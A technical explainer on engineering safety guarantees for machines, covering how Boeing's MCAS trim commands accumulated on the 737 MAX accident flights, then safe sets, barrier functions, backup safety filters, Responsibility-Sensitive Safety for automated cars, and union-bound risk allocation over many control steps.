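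The regulator's flight-test guidance allowed manufacturers to make this assumption, that pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column. In the simple model, Boeing was treating the pilot as part of the system. The stabilizer alone has *a* = 1, but with a pilot who corrects it completely after every activation, the system has *a* = 0. If pilots behave this way, the displacement never exceeds a single increment.

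Limiting each MCAS activation doesn't hold the total displacement to the same limit if pilots correct only part of it. Suppose MCAS adds 2.5 degrees each time, and the crew then removes a constant fraction of the whole displacement. If they remove 80 per cent, the peak settles at about 3.1 degrees. If they remove half, it settles at 5 degrees, twice the limit on one activation. The total stays bounded in both cases because the effect of each activation fades with every correction. But if the crew always removes 2 degrees, the displacement grows by half a degree every cycle, and after 20 cycles the stabilizer is 10 degrees out of place.

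Boeing tested the assumption under fairly mild conditions. Pilots in a simulator responded to a stabilizer that moved as fast and for as long as it would in an MCAS activation. Boeing did not simulate the failed sensor, so the pilots had none of the other alarms it would set off. Based on its assessment, Boeing rated erroneous activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two classes below "catastrophic". The NTSB found that the pilots on both accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight responded differently from each other and from what Boeing had assumed.

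Accounts differ on how large a movement the simulator pilots faced. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests included erroneous movement up to the maximum that MCAS could command. But according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5 degrees nor repeated activation, because of the lower hazard rating. The aviation site AirInsight lists a similar finding and a warning that repeated activation without enough re-trimming would drive the stabilizer to its maximum deflection.

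The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though a change during development may explain some of the confusion. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, where a small movement of the stabilizer has a large effect. It later extended the function to low speeds, which needed larger movements. The JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software after Boeing added the low-speed values. Boeing had decided that the high-speed case was the critical one, so it saw no need to update the analysis.

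That choice may have been defensible for a single increment, since moving the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at low speed has about the same effect as a smaller movement at high speed. But it was a bad choice for a sum of increments, because an aircraft can speed up while the stabilizer stays displaced. To show that the MAX handled acceptably when out of trim, Boeing had used a displacement of 0.6 degrees, or three seconds of movement at the normal trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second. One full MCAS increment was more than four times as large.

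### Which accumulation each correction stops

Boeing made three changes to MCAS itself before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Any one of them would have helped on the accident flights, but they protect against different things.

The revised software reads both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The sensors on the accident flights differed by about 20 and 59 degrees, so this comparison would have stopped the false activations. It prevents the accumulation caused by responding repeatedly to one lasting fault.

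The software also uses the median of the two current sensor readings and its own previous result, so a small oscillation in one sensor has little effect. Without this, an oscillating signal could cross the activation threshold many times.

The comparison can't catch an error that both sensors share, or one below 5.5 degrees. The FAA's advisory board tried a difference of 5.4 degrees in the simulator, presumably because of that threshold. If the aircraft detects a failure in one sensor's electrical circuit, MCAS keeps working with the other sensor alone. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

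MCAS's nose-down movements during one period of high angle of attack can now add up to no more than a single increment. A pilot's trim input only pauses MCAS, which may continue up to that limit when the pilot releases the switch. It can't start afresh until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold. On the Lion Air flight, where the false reading lasted from take-off to the crash, these rules would have allowed one activation instead of more than 20.

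It doesn't limit the number of events. If the measured angle keeps rising and falling across the threshold, each rise can start a new activation. MCAS should turn the stabilizer back after each event, but only by the amount it has added since the pilot's last trim input.

The software now records where the stabilizer was when MCAS first acted and compares this with its current position. If the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the limit so that a pilot can still hold the aircraft level with the column, without using the trim or cutout switches. The limit stops movements from adding up across events, whatever caused them. It is the only one of the changes that would still work if the designers had overlooked some way for MCAS to start again. The FAA doesn't expect the limit ever to be reached.

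Even this limit resets, because the software takes a new reference position after one unbroken minute on autopilot or five unbroken minutes of manual flight below the activation threshold. A displacement that survived the reset would in principle become part of the new reference, and MCAS could add to it, but a crew that has flown normally for five minutes has probably trimmed the aircraft.

### The other causes

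Accumulation alone did not cause the crashes. If the original MCAS had compared its two sensors, it would not have activated on either aircraft. The JATR criticises MCAS for having neither a means of comparing sensors nor limits of authority, by which it means caps on how far the function could move the stabilizer in total.

HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that an earlier repair had left a sensor 21 degrees out of alignment, and that nobody noticed when mechanics fitted it to the Lion Air plane the day before the crash. The investigators could not establish whether the mechanics had done the installation test properly, but a correct test would have revealed the error. The sensor's maker has since added an independent final check to its repair instructions, and the FAA made airlines test both sensors on every MAX before it flew again.

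The crews also had to deal with several warnings at once. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. None of these indicated a problem with the stabilizer. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed should have been standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional gauge. According to HeraldNet, neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS.

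These failures made the accumulation more dangerous because they interfered with the pilot's correction, which was the only thing meant to stop it. A pilot working through an airspeed warning while the column shakes will probably trim late and too little. That would have mattered far less if the software had capped the total. A cap on MCAS would not have covered every fault, however. In their review after the crashes, Boeing and the FAA found that a very rare failure inside a flight computer could also move the stabilizer. Boeing dealt with that separately by making each of the two flight computers check the other's trim commands and shut off wrong ones.

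### A checklist for repeated commands

The same fault can occur in a robot. Suppose a gripper squeezes 2 N harder whenever its slip sensor detects that an object is slipping, up to ten times a second. If the sensor sticks, the gripper reaches 140 N, the limit for clamping a person's hand, in seven seconds. The designer of such a machine should ask three questions:

1. **Does the effect fade?** The grip force stays until the controller reduces it, so it doesn't fade unaided. The designer may reply that the controller relaxes the grip once the slipping stops, but a stuck sensor prevents that too. If the fading depends on a sensor, a piece of software or a person, the test has to include the failure of that part.
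2. **What resets the count?** Suppose the designer allows five tightenings per grasp, or 10 N. If a flicker in the contact sensor counts as a new grasp, the gripper can add another 10 N without ever having let go. The count should return to zero only when the extra force has.
3. **Is there a limit on the state as well as on the increment?** A cap on the total grip force stops the tightening whatever its cause, provided that the gripper doesn't rely on the slip sensor to enforce it. The cap also has to leave room for recovery. In this case, someone with a trapped finger must still be able to pull it out.

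## Making each check guarantee a safe continuation

A cap on a gripper's total force works because the gripper can stop tightening almost at once. A moving car needs time to stop, so a rule that only forbids collisions takes effect too late to prevent one. Checking each step can still protect the car, but the check has to test whether the car will still be able to avoid a collision after that step.

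### A check that passes until the crash is certain

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres a second and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. A car that travels at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *b* stops in *v*²/(2*b*). This car therefore needs at least 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. The controller issues ten commands a second. Before each one, it checks that the car won't hit anything in the next 0.1 seconds, during which the car covers 2 metres.

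With 25 metres left, the car can only just stop. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it has 23 metres left and braking can no longer prevent a crash. The check still passes eleven more times, at every step from 23 metres down to 3. It first fails at 1 metre, where full braking reduces the impact speed from 20 metres a second to 19.6.

Looking further ahead helps, but no fixed look-ahead is long enough for every speed. If the controller assumes constant speed, then at 20 metres a second it has to check the next 1.25 seconds to catch the danger in time. At 40 metres a second, the car needs 100 metres to stop, so the controller has to check the next 2.5 seconds.

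The remedy is to permit an action only if a safe continuation, in this case full braking, remains after it. The controller calculates what the car's distance from the wall and speed would be at the end of the step, and permits the command only if that distance is at least the stopping distance at that speed. With 26 metres left, it rejects another step at 20 metres a second, which would leave 24 metres when the car needs 25 to stop. The car brakes instead and stops a metre from the wall. The new check still covers only one step and takes hardly any more computing.

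### Safe sets and the argument by induction

The same method works for any machine for which engineers can find a safe set. Let the state change according to *x*(*k*+1) = *f*(*x*(*k*), *u*(*k*), *w*(*k*)), where *u* is the command and *w* is a disturbance that stays within a known range *W*. A set *S* is a safe set if none of its states is harmful in itself and

$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is a permitted } u \text{ such that } f(x,u,w) \in S \text{ for every } w \in W$$

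The same command has to work for every disturbance in the range, because the controller chooses it before the disturbance is known. Control theorists call such a set robustly controlled invariant.

For the car, the safe set contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance. The set of all states in which the car hasn't hit the wall is not a safe set, because a car 10 metres from the wall and approaching it at 20 metres a second will crash whatever command it receives.

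Suppose the car starts in the safe set and the controller permits only commands that keep it there. By definition, every state in the set has at least one such command, so the controller can always pick one, and the car is in the set at every step. No state in the set is a crash, so the car has not crashed at any check. Engineers also have to rule out harm between checks. Here, the car can't crash between checks because a car driving towards a wall is closest to it at the end of the step.

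Because this argument doesn't depend on the number of steps, the guarantee is as strong after a million commands as after one. A bound obtained by multiplying a per-step limit by the number of steps gets weaker with every command.

Safe sets can also cover quantities that run down, such as battery charge, if the state includes them. The delivery robot's safe set contains every state in which the robot has enough charge left to get home. If it starts with a full battery and uses 1 per cent every 100 metres, the check turns it round after 5 kilometres.

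Finding a safe set is the hard part. For a car facing a wall, only two quantities matter, speed and distance, and a formula connects them. With six quantities and 100 possible values for each, there are a trillion combinations to test. Engineers therefore often use a smaller safe set that they can describe with a formula, even though the machine will then refuse some safe actions.

### Barrier functions

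A test that only asks whether the next state is in the safe set allows the car to race up to the edge of the set and then brake as hard as it can. A barrier function makes the approach more gradual. It is a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. The controller permits a command only if

$$h(x(k+1)) \ge \alpha\, h(x(k)), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

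If *h* starts at or above zero, it stays there. After one step, *h* is at least α*h*(*x*(0)), after two steps at least α²*h*(*x*(0)), and after *k* steps

$$h(x(k)) \ge \alpha^k\, h(x(0)) \ge 0$$

At each step, the system may use at most a fraction 1 − α of its remaining margin. It may use the whole margin in one step if α is 0, and none of it if α is 1.

For the car, *h* can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At a constant 20 metres a second, *h* falls by 2 metres per step, so the car may keep this speed only while 2 is at most (1 − α)*h*. If α is 0, the car must be at least 27 metres from the wall to keep this speed. If α is 0.5, it must be at least 29 metres away, and if α is 0.9, at least 45. The car with α = 0.9 starts slowing much earlier, but it can brake gently. At 43 metres, braking at about 0.8 metres per second squared is enough to satisfy the condition.

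The proof works only if, at every step, at least one command meets the condition. Full braking does so here, because the stopping distance shrinks by exactly as much as the distance to the wall, and *h* stays the same. This would no longer hold if a designer instead set *h* to the distance minus 10 metres, to keep the car 10 metres from the wall. At 12 metres and 20 metres a second, this *h* is 2, and with α = 0.9 it has to be at least 1.8 after the next step, but even full braking reduces it to 0.04. The controller would have no permitted command, so the function would offer no protection when the car needed it.

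The disturbances must also stay within their assumed range. If they are random and have no firm limit, engineers can usually bound only the probability that *h* becomes negative.

### Keeping a backup action ready

A safety filter needs only a backup action it can simulate, not a formula for the whole safe set. When the main controller proposes a command, the filter calculates where that command would leave the machine and simulates the backup from there. If the backup would end safely, with the machine at rest and nothing in its way, the filter passes the command and stores the backup. If not, it blocks the command and carries out the backup it stored one step earlier. As long as a safe backup exists at the start, the filter always has one. It can also use the stored backup if a calculation fails or takes too long.

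*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes a common design of this kind, the simplex architecture. It has a complex main controller designed for comfort and progress, a simple backup controller designed for safety, and a decision module that switches between them. The safety proof covers only the decision module, the backup controller and the physics of the machine, so the main controller can include a neural network.

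The timing of the switch is easy to get wrong. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, modelled a car that has to stop at a set point on the hard shoulder. As in the wall example, the car is in the safe set when its distance to the point is at least its stopping distance. They wrote the model in Event-B, a formal language for building a system in stages and proving each stage consistent with the one before. While attempting the proof, they found that the switching rule has to look two control cycles ahead. The main controller still acts during the current cycle, so a decision to switch takes effect only in the next one. If the decision module leaves the main controller in charge for the next cycle as well, the car must still be able to stop after both cycles.

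In the wall example, suppose the main controller might accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared. A decision module that checks one cycle ahead would switch to the backup with 27.8 metres left, while one that checks two cycles ahead would switch with 30.6 metres left. The difference is less than a car's length, but only the earlier switch leaves the car enough room to stop.

Predictive controllers have a related problem. They plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first, and then plan again. Suppose the controller plans one second ahead and the car is 23 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres a second. If the car keeps that speed, it will still be 3 metres from the wall after one second, so the controller has a collision-free plan even though the crash is certain. A few steps later, it finds no collision-free plan.

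The usual remedy is to require the last state of every plan to lie in a safe set, called a terminal set. For example, the car might have to end each plan with at least its stopping distance left. At the next step, the controller can take the unused part of the old plan and add one braking command at the end. This gives another valid plan, so the controller always has one to follow, even if it doesn't find a better one in time.

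Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, formally verified and tested a design with two layers of backup for a main controller, which was a research prototype from Mazda. The first backup could change lanes and stop at a chosen place on the hard shoulder. The proof guaranteed that the car would reach that place without a collision as long as the other cars kept a constant speed. If they changed speed, a second backup abandoned the goal and kept a safe distance. The proof then guaranteed only that the car would avoid collisions, provided the other cars did not run into it from behind.

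In one simulated test of the design, the car started at 14 metres a second, with three others around it at 10 metres a second, and had to stop 180 metres further on. The first backup began to accelerate the car to merge between two cars in the next lane. Then the front one braked at 3 metres per second squared for half a second, so the simpler backup took over and slowed the car in its own lane. Once the braking ended, the first backup resumed the manoeuvre and brought the car to the stopping place. In another run, the braking lasted two seconds and the stopping place was only 120 metres away, so the car merged behind both cars instead of between them.

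No simulated run ended in a collision, and the car reached its stopping place in every run where the other cars didn't brake. Simulations can expose a mistake in the program, but they don't show how real brakes and tyres will behave.

A system with several controllers can also switch between them forever without reaching its goal. Eberhart and colleagues deal with this by limiting the number of switches or using a timer.

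### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Unlike a wall, other road users move and make their own decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye adapted the stopping check to traffic in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules about what a driver may assume of others. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, but don't claim that it will never be in one.

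In the simplest case, one car follows another in a single lane. The following car assumes that the one in front may brake suddenly, but not harder than some maximum rate. It also allows for its own response time, during which it might even be accelerating. The minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

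*v*r and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b*r or harder, and the front car brakes at *b*f or more gently.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car.

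| Term | What it allows for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v*rρ | the rear car's travel at its present speed during the response time | 10.0 m |
| ½*a*ρ² | extra travel because it accelerates | 0.4 m |
| (*v*r + *a*ρ)²/2*b*r | the rear car's braking distance from 21.5 metres a second | 57.8 m |
| −*v*f²/2*b*f | the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted | −25.0 m |

The total is about 43 metres, or a little over two seconds of driving. The result depends heavily on the parameters. Hasuo mentions a published set with the same braking rates, a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which reduces the gap to 34 metres. If the rear car in the original example could also count on braking at 8 metres per second squared, 14 metres would be enough.

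When the gap becomes smaller than the safe distance, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. It may do anything during the response time except accelerate faster than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b*r or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

For two cars driving towards each other, the model adds the two stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second and brake at 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 136 metres. RSS allows different braking rates for the two cars, and the one on the wrong side of the road is expected to brake harder.

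The model treats sideways distance in much the same way. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses this definition. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if one drifts towards the other, it has to stop drifting. Cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so the one behind has to brake.

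### Why the rule covers a whole journey

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed these rules to prevent "butterfly effects" (delayed accidents) that are the car's own fault. Their proof divides a journey into stretches that each begin with a safe gap.

The first stretch begins with a safe gap because the rear car may not set off while the gap is unsafe. If the gap then stays safe for the rest of the journey, the rear car can't hit the one in front, since a gap must become unsafe before it closes. If the gap does become unsafe, it equals the minimum safe distance at that moment, and the proper response begins. That distance is long enough for the rear car to accelerate throughout its response time and still stop behind the front car, whatever the front car does, as long as it brakes no harder than its limit. The cars therefore can't collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped.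 Once stopped, the rear car may not set off until the gap is safe, so in both cases the next stretch also begins with a safe gap and the argument repeats.

During the response, the gap can shrink well below 43 metres, so the states with at least the minimum gap don't form a safe set by themselves. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, based their proof on a condition that holds throughout the response as well. If both cars braked now, each at the rate the model assigns to it, the rear car would stop behind the front car. As a barrier function, this is

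$$h = \text{gap} + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} - \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r}$$

In the example, *h* is about 18 metres when the gap is 43 metres. If the rear car accelerates during its half-second response while the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, *h* falls to zero. From then on, the rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared or harder, and *h* can't fall further. The response time therefore accounts for 18 of the 43 metres, and the other 25 are needed because the model assumes that the front car's brakes are twice as effective.

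### What formal verification found

A proof on paper can contain mistakes, especially when it covers many cases. Strauss and Mitsch wrote the rules for cars in one lane as a formal model and checked them with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about machines whose motion is continuous but whose controllers act in steps. They confirmed that the rules prevent collisions between cars traveling in the same direction and between cars approaching head-on.

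They also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible. If the starting gap is any shorter, some behaviour within the model's limits ends in a collision. A shorter gap can therefore be guaranteed safe only under different assumptions.

Strauss and Mitsch's proof does not cover sideways movement, which they left for later work. A car has to stop between driving forwards and reversing, but it can drift left and then right without stopping, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends formal proofs to intersections and presents its framework as the first to do so.

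The formula requires the rear car's assumed braking to be weaker than the front car's. Hasuo's proof highlights this condition, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use in their proof but mention only in passing. When the condition holds, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. If the rear car brakes harder than the front car, the gap can be smallest at some point in between.

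Suppose the rear car travels at 30 metres a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car travels at 20 and brakes at 4. If the rear car responds instantly, it stops in 56.25 metres and the front car in 50, so the formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 metres. But the rear car is faster for the first 2.5 seconds, and gains 12.5 metres in that time. If it started 7 metres behind, it would hit the front car while both were still moving. This could happen in practice, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest assuming stronger braking for robotic cars than for human drivers. An engineer who follows this advice has to keep the rear car's assumed braking below the front car's, or use a different formula.

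A proof about the rules also doesn't guarantee that the car's software follows them. Strauss and Mitsch simulated a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started to brake. A monitor derived from their proof raised an alarm at that step, and the simulated car later hit the one in front. The car would have avoided the collision if it had made the proper response when the alarm sounded.

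### When the assumptions fail

The proof does not guarantee safety if the front car brakes harder than the model assumes. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. If the rear car then accelerates during its response time and brakes at only 4, it hits the front car at about 6 metres per second.

However, the rear car may brake harder than the minimum, and in this case 4.4 metres per second squared would be enough. Even if the front car hit a lorry and stopped instantly, a rear car that kept a constant speed during its response time and then braked at 8 metres per second squared would stop in 35 metres, well within the 43-metre gap. This extra margin exists only because the model assumes the rear car brakes gently. The guarantee doesn't include it, and it disappears on an icy road.

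Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no car can know exactly how hard the one in front can brake. Assuming unlimited braking would be safest, but every car would then have to treat the one in front as if it were already standing still, which in the example would increase the gap from 43 to 68 metres. They argue that regulators should choose reasonable values, which would also settle what drivers may expect of each other. Hasuo similarly argues that if a comet hit the front car, nobody would hold the driver behind responsible. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't protect the people in the rear car.

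The values also have to match the road conditions. If the rear car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet surface, it needs a gap of 62 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet roads, ice and snow, but the car has to detect the change before it needs to brake.

A car near several other road users might face contradictory demands. RSS avoids many of these by considering each road user separately. Each one may impose an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest limit. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up for someone behind it. If they did, a car between a tailgater and a braking lorry might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

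A drawback of this simplicity is that, under RSS, the rear driver alone is responsible for a rear-end collision. Suppose a human driver is 15 metres behind the car, both are travelling at 20 metres a second, and the driver takes a second to react. If the car makes an emergency stop, the driver covers 20 metres before starting to brake and hits it even if both brake equally hard. Because the collision counts as the other driver's fault, the car's guarantee still holds even though its passengers may be injured.

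RSS also requires a car to take evasive action if someone else breaks the rules, as long as it still meets its obligations to everyone else and doesn't endanger a third party. For example, if a car in the next lane keeps moving over, the threatened car may brake or swerve. It plans the manoeuvre by assuming that the other car will carry on as it is now. That assumption may be wrong, since the other driver is already behaving badly, so evasion isn't guaranteed to succeed.

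For pedestrians, the rules use lower speeds and accelerations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of someone standing in a residential street who might start to walk in any direction. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the person could move half a metre before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. If the person runs instead, the car must avoid a much larger area.

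All these calculations use measured distances and speeds. If the sensors in the 43-metre example overestimate the gap by 2 metres and the front car's speed by 1 metre a second, the true gap is about 4.4 metres too short. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin based on the largest expected error, which would work here.

A safety margin doesn't help if the sensors miss the other car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent systems should be able to detect every object. If each fails about once in 30,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a billion hours. Engineers can test for the higher failure rate with recorded driving data, but they can't realistically test for the lower one. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because heavy rain or thick fog may impair both systems at once.

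### The cost of caution

At 20 metres a second, a lane of 4.5-metre cars keeping 43-metre gaps can carry about 1,500 cars an hour. In heavy traffic, drivers often leave much less room, and some will pull into a gap of that length. Each time, the car behind may have to brake to restore its distance.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and hold up traffic. They reject, for example, a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed. Similarly, a child might be standing behind any parked car, but a driver who assumed the worst about every hidden area would hardly move. The model therefore needs assumptions about what is likely to emerge from these areas, and how fast.

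Part of the caution comes from relying on braking alone. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic situations for testing, notes that a car may avoid a crash by braking and steering together when braking alone would fail. The advantage of swerving grows with speed. At 30 metres a second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop. If it can accelerate sideways at 3 metres per second squared, it can move 2 metres to the side within about 35 metres, not counting the room it needs to straighten out. Hasuo cites work that adds swerving to the RSS responses, which allows shorter gaps. But the car needs free space beside it to swerve, so the check must also cover the next lane.

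Hasuo notes that the proper response in RSS can be harsh, because its only purpose is safety. Using RSS in a safety filter limits how often and how long that response is used. If the main controller usually keeps a comfortable distance, the filter rarely has to intervene, and it hands back control once the gap is safe again.

Engineers also have to write and prove separate rules for each of the many types of situation, such as following, merging or crossing. Hasuo recommends using the filter even with an incomplete set of rules, since each proven rule stays valid and engineers can add more over time. In situations that no rule covers yet, the main controller operates without the filter.

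## Bounding the probability of harm over many steps

Safe sets depend on known limits for every disturbance, but wind gusts and errors in a position estimate often have no known limit. Engineers then have to accept some chance of failure at each step and try to keep the chance of failure over the whole run small.

### From a chance per step to a chance per hour

Take the robot vacuum cleaner again, with ten steps a second and a one-in-a-million chance of a breakage in each. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one breakage in *N* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so

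$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{36000} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 per cent. After a full day, the chance is 58 per cent.

The same arithmetic can convert a target per hour into a limit per step. In their calculation about test driving, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a target of one death per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. At ten steps a second, that target allows a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step. At the Franka arm's 1,000 commands a second, it allows about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶. The two limits are equally strict, because each step of the faster controller covers a hundredth of the time. A failure probability per step therefore means little unless the engineer also states how long a step lasts.

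### The union bound

Real steps are rarely independent, so engineers often use a bound that doesn't need independence. For any two events *A* and *B*,

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A) + P(B)$$

Adding further events one at a time in the same way gives the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } N \text{ steps}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N$$

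The derivation drops only the probability of overlap between events, which can't be negative, so the bound holds however the events are related. In the example, the union bound gives 3.6 per cent for an hour, only slightly more than the 3.5 per cent for independent steps.

It can greatly overestimate the risk when failures occur together. In each row below, the average chance of failure per step is one in a million.

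| How failures occur | Chance of at least one in an hour |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in the same hour | 3.6% |
| Independently | 3.5% |
| In bursts of 100 consecutive steps | about 0.036% |
| In every step of one hour in a million | 0.0001% |

The last row could describe a sensor that fails for one entire hour in a million and works perfectly the rest of the time. The union bound is then 36,000 times too high. The first row shows that the formula for independent steps isn't an upper bound, since the true chance can be slightly higher.

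The sum of the steps' failure probabilities equals the average number of failures, however correlated the failures are. If every failed step breaks another vase, the average damage per hour is the same in all four rows. Correlation does change the probability that anything breaks, so it matters to an owner who cares about that rather than the average bill.

### Dividing the permitted risk

A planner can use the union bound to limit the risk of a whole run. A chance constraint on all the steps together is called a joint chance constraint:

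$$P(x_k \text{ is safe for every } k = 1, \dots, N) \ge 1 - R$$

Here *R* is the permitted risk for the run. Checking this constraint exactly is difficult because the planner has to account for every combination of disturbances at once. This means computing an integral that gets harder with every added dimension (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*). The usual shortcut is to give each step its own share *r*k of the risk, with the shares adding up to at most *R*. If every step keeps to its share, the union bound guarantees that the risk for the whole run is at most *R*.

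Each share of the risk then determines a safety distance. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a lobby in 100 steps with a permitted total risk of 1 per cent, and its position error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. With equal shares, each step has a permitted failure probability of 0.01 per cent. The error exceeds 3.7 standard deviations with that probability, so the planned path must stay at least 37 centimetres from every obstacle.

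If the robot passes close to a glass cabinet in only five of the steps, equal shares waste most of the permitted risk on open floor. The planner could give those five steps 0.19 per cent each and divide the remaining 0.05 per cent among the other 95. The robot may then pass 29 centimetres from the cabinet. The required distance elsewhere rises to 44 centimetres, which does not matter if there is room. The total risk is still at most 1 per cent.

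This method is called risk allocation. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares it to dividing a scarce resource and credits the idea to Ono and Williams (2008). They give the example of a race car driver, who gains time by taking a riskier path through a corner but would gain nothing by driving close to the barrier on a straight.

Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, proposed solving the problem in two stages, one for the shares and one for the plan. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, use a version of this method:

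1. Start with shares that allow a plan, such as equal ones, and find the cheapest plan that respects them.
2. Calculate the risk that this plan really takes at each step.
3. Where the real risk is below the share, reduce the share.
4. Give the risk saved to the steps that use their whole share, and plan again.

Giving a step a larger share never raises the cost of the best plan, so the cost falls or stays the same from one round to the next. The planner stops when the improvement becomes negligible.

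Pilipovsky and Tsiotras compared optimized and equal shares of the total risk limit in a simulated meeting of two spacecraft. The approaching craft had limited thrust and had to stay within a region in the other's line of sight. Equal shares forced the craft to steer more precisely than the task required. When the shares were optimized, the planner tended to allow more variation in the craft's final position while still respecting the limit.

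A planner can remove some of the waste without optimization. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) considers robots that must stay outside flat-sided obstacles. A robot is outside a box if it is beyond any one of its sides, so the planner can choose one side and give the others no share of the permitted risk. For a 20-step plan around three four-sided boxes with a permitted risk of 5 per cent, this makes each remaining share four times as large and reduces the safety distance from 3.5 to 3.1 standard deviations.

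Accepting four times the risk shortens the distance so little because a normal distribution has very thin tails. Even at 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, the robot in the lobby would need a distance of only 7.5 standard deviations, or 75 centimetres. But nobody knows whether position errors still follow a normal distribution that far out. If the designer knows only the average and the standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with those values, requires about 6 million standard deviations, or 600 kilometres. Any useful guarantee at such low probabilities therefore depends on what the designer assumes about errors that hardly anyone has observed.

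The planner can also choose how strongly later commands correct for earlier disturbances. Barbosa and Löfberg point out that optimizing these corrections together with the shares is much harder, and that alternating between the two may never converge to a solution. Their planner instead chooses from a prepared set of corrections, so standard software can optimize both at once.

The union bound remains loose even when the allowed risk is divided optimally among the steps. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compares routes planned for a simulated vehicle with and without the bound, and finds that the bound makes both the choice of route and the estimate of its safety more conservative.

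A chance constraint also covers only the steps in the plan, and a predictive controller makes a new plan at every step. If each new plan is allowed the full 1 per cent risk, a controller that makes 36,000 plans an hour has no useful limit on its risk over that hour.

### From a barrier condition to a probability

Risk allocation needs a plan with a definite number of steps. A safety filter checks one command at a time, so its designer needs another way to limit the risk of a run. With known limits on the disturbance, the filter can keep a barrier function *h* from falling below α times its present value. With random disturbances, it can enforce this condition on average:

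$$\mathbb{E}[h(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \ge \alpha\, h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

The left side is the average value of *h* after the next step, given the present state.

The average of *h* over the possible next positions isn't the same as the value of *h* at the average next position. Suppose a robot walks along a path 1 metre wide, and *h* is 0.25 − *y*², where *y* is its distance from the centre line in metres. If it aims for the centre and its next position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, *h* at its average position is 0.25. But every deviation from the centre lowers *h*, so the average of *h* is 0.24.

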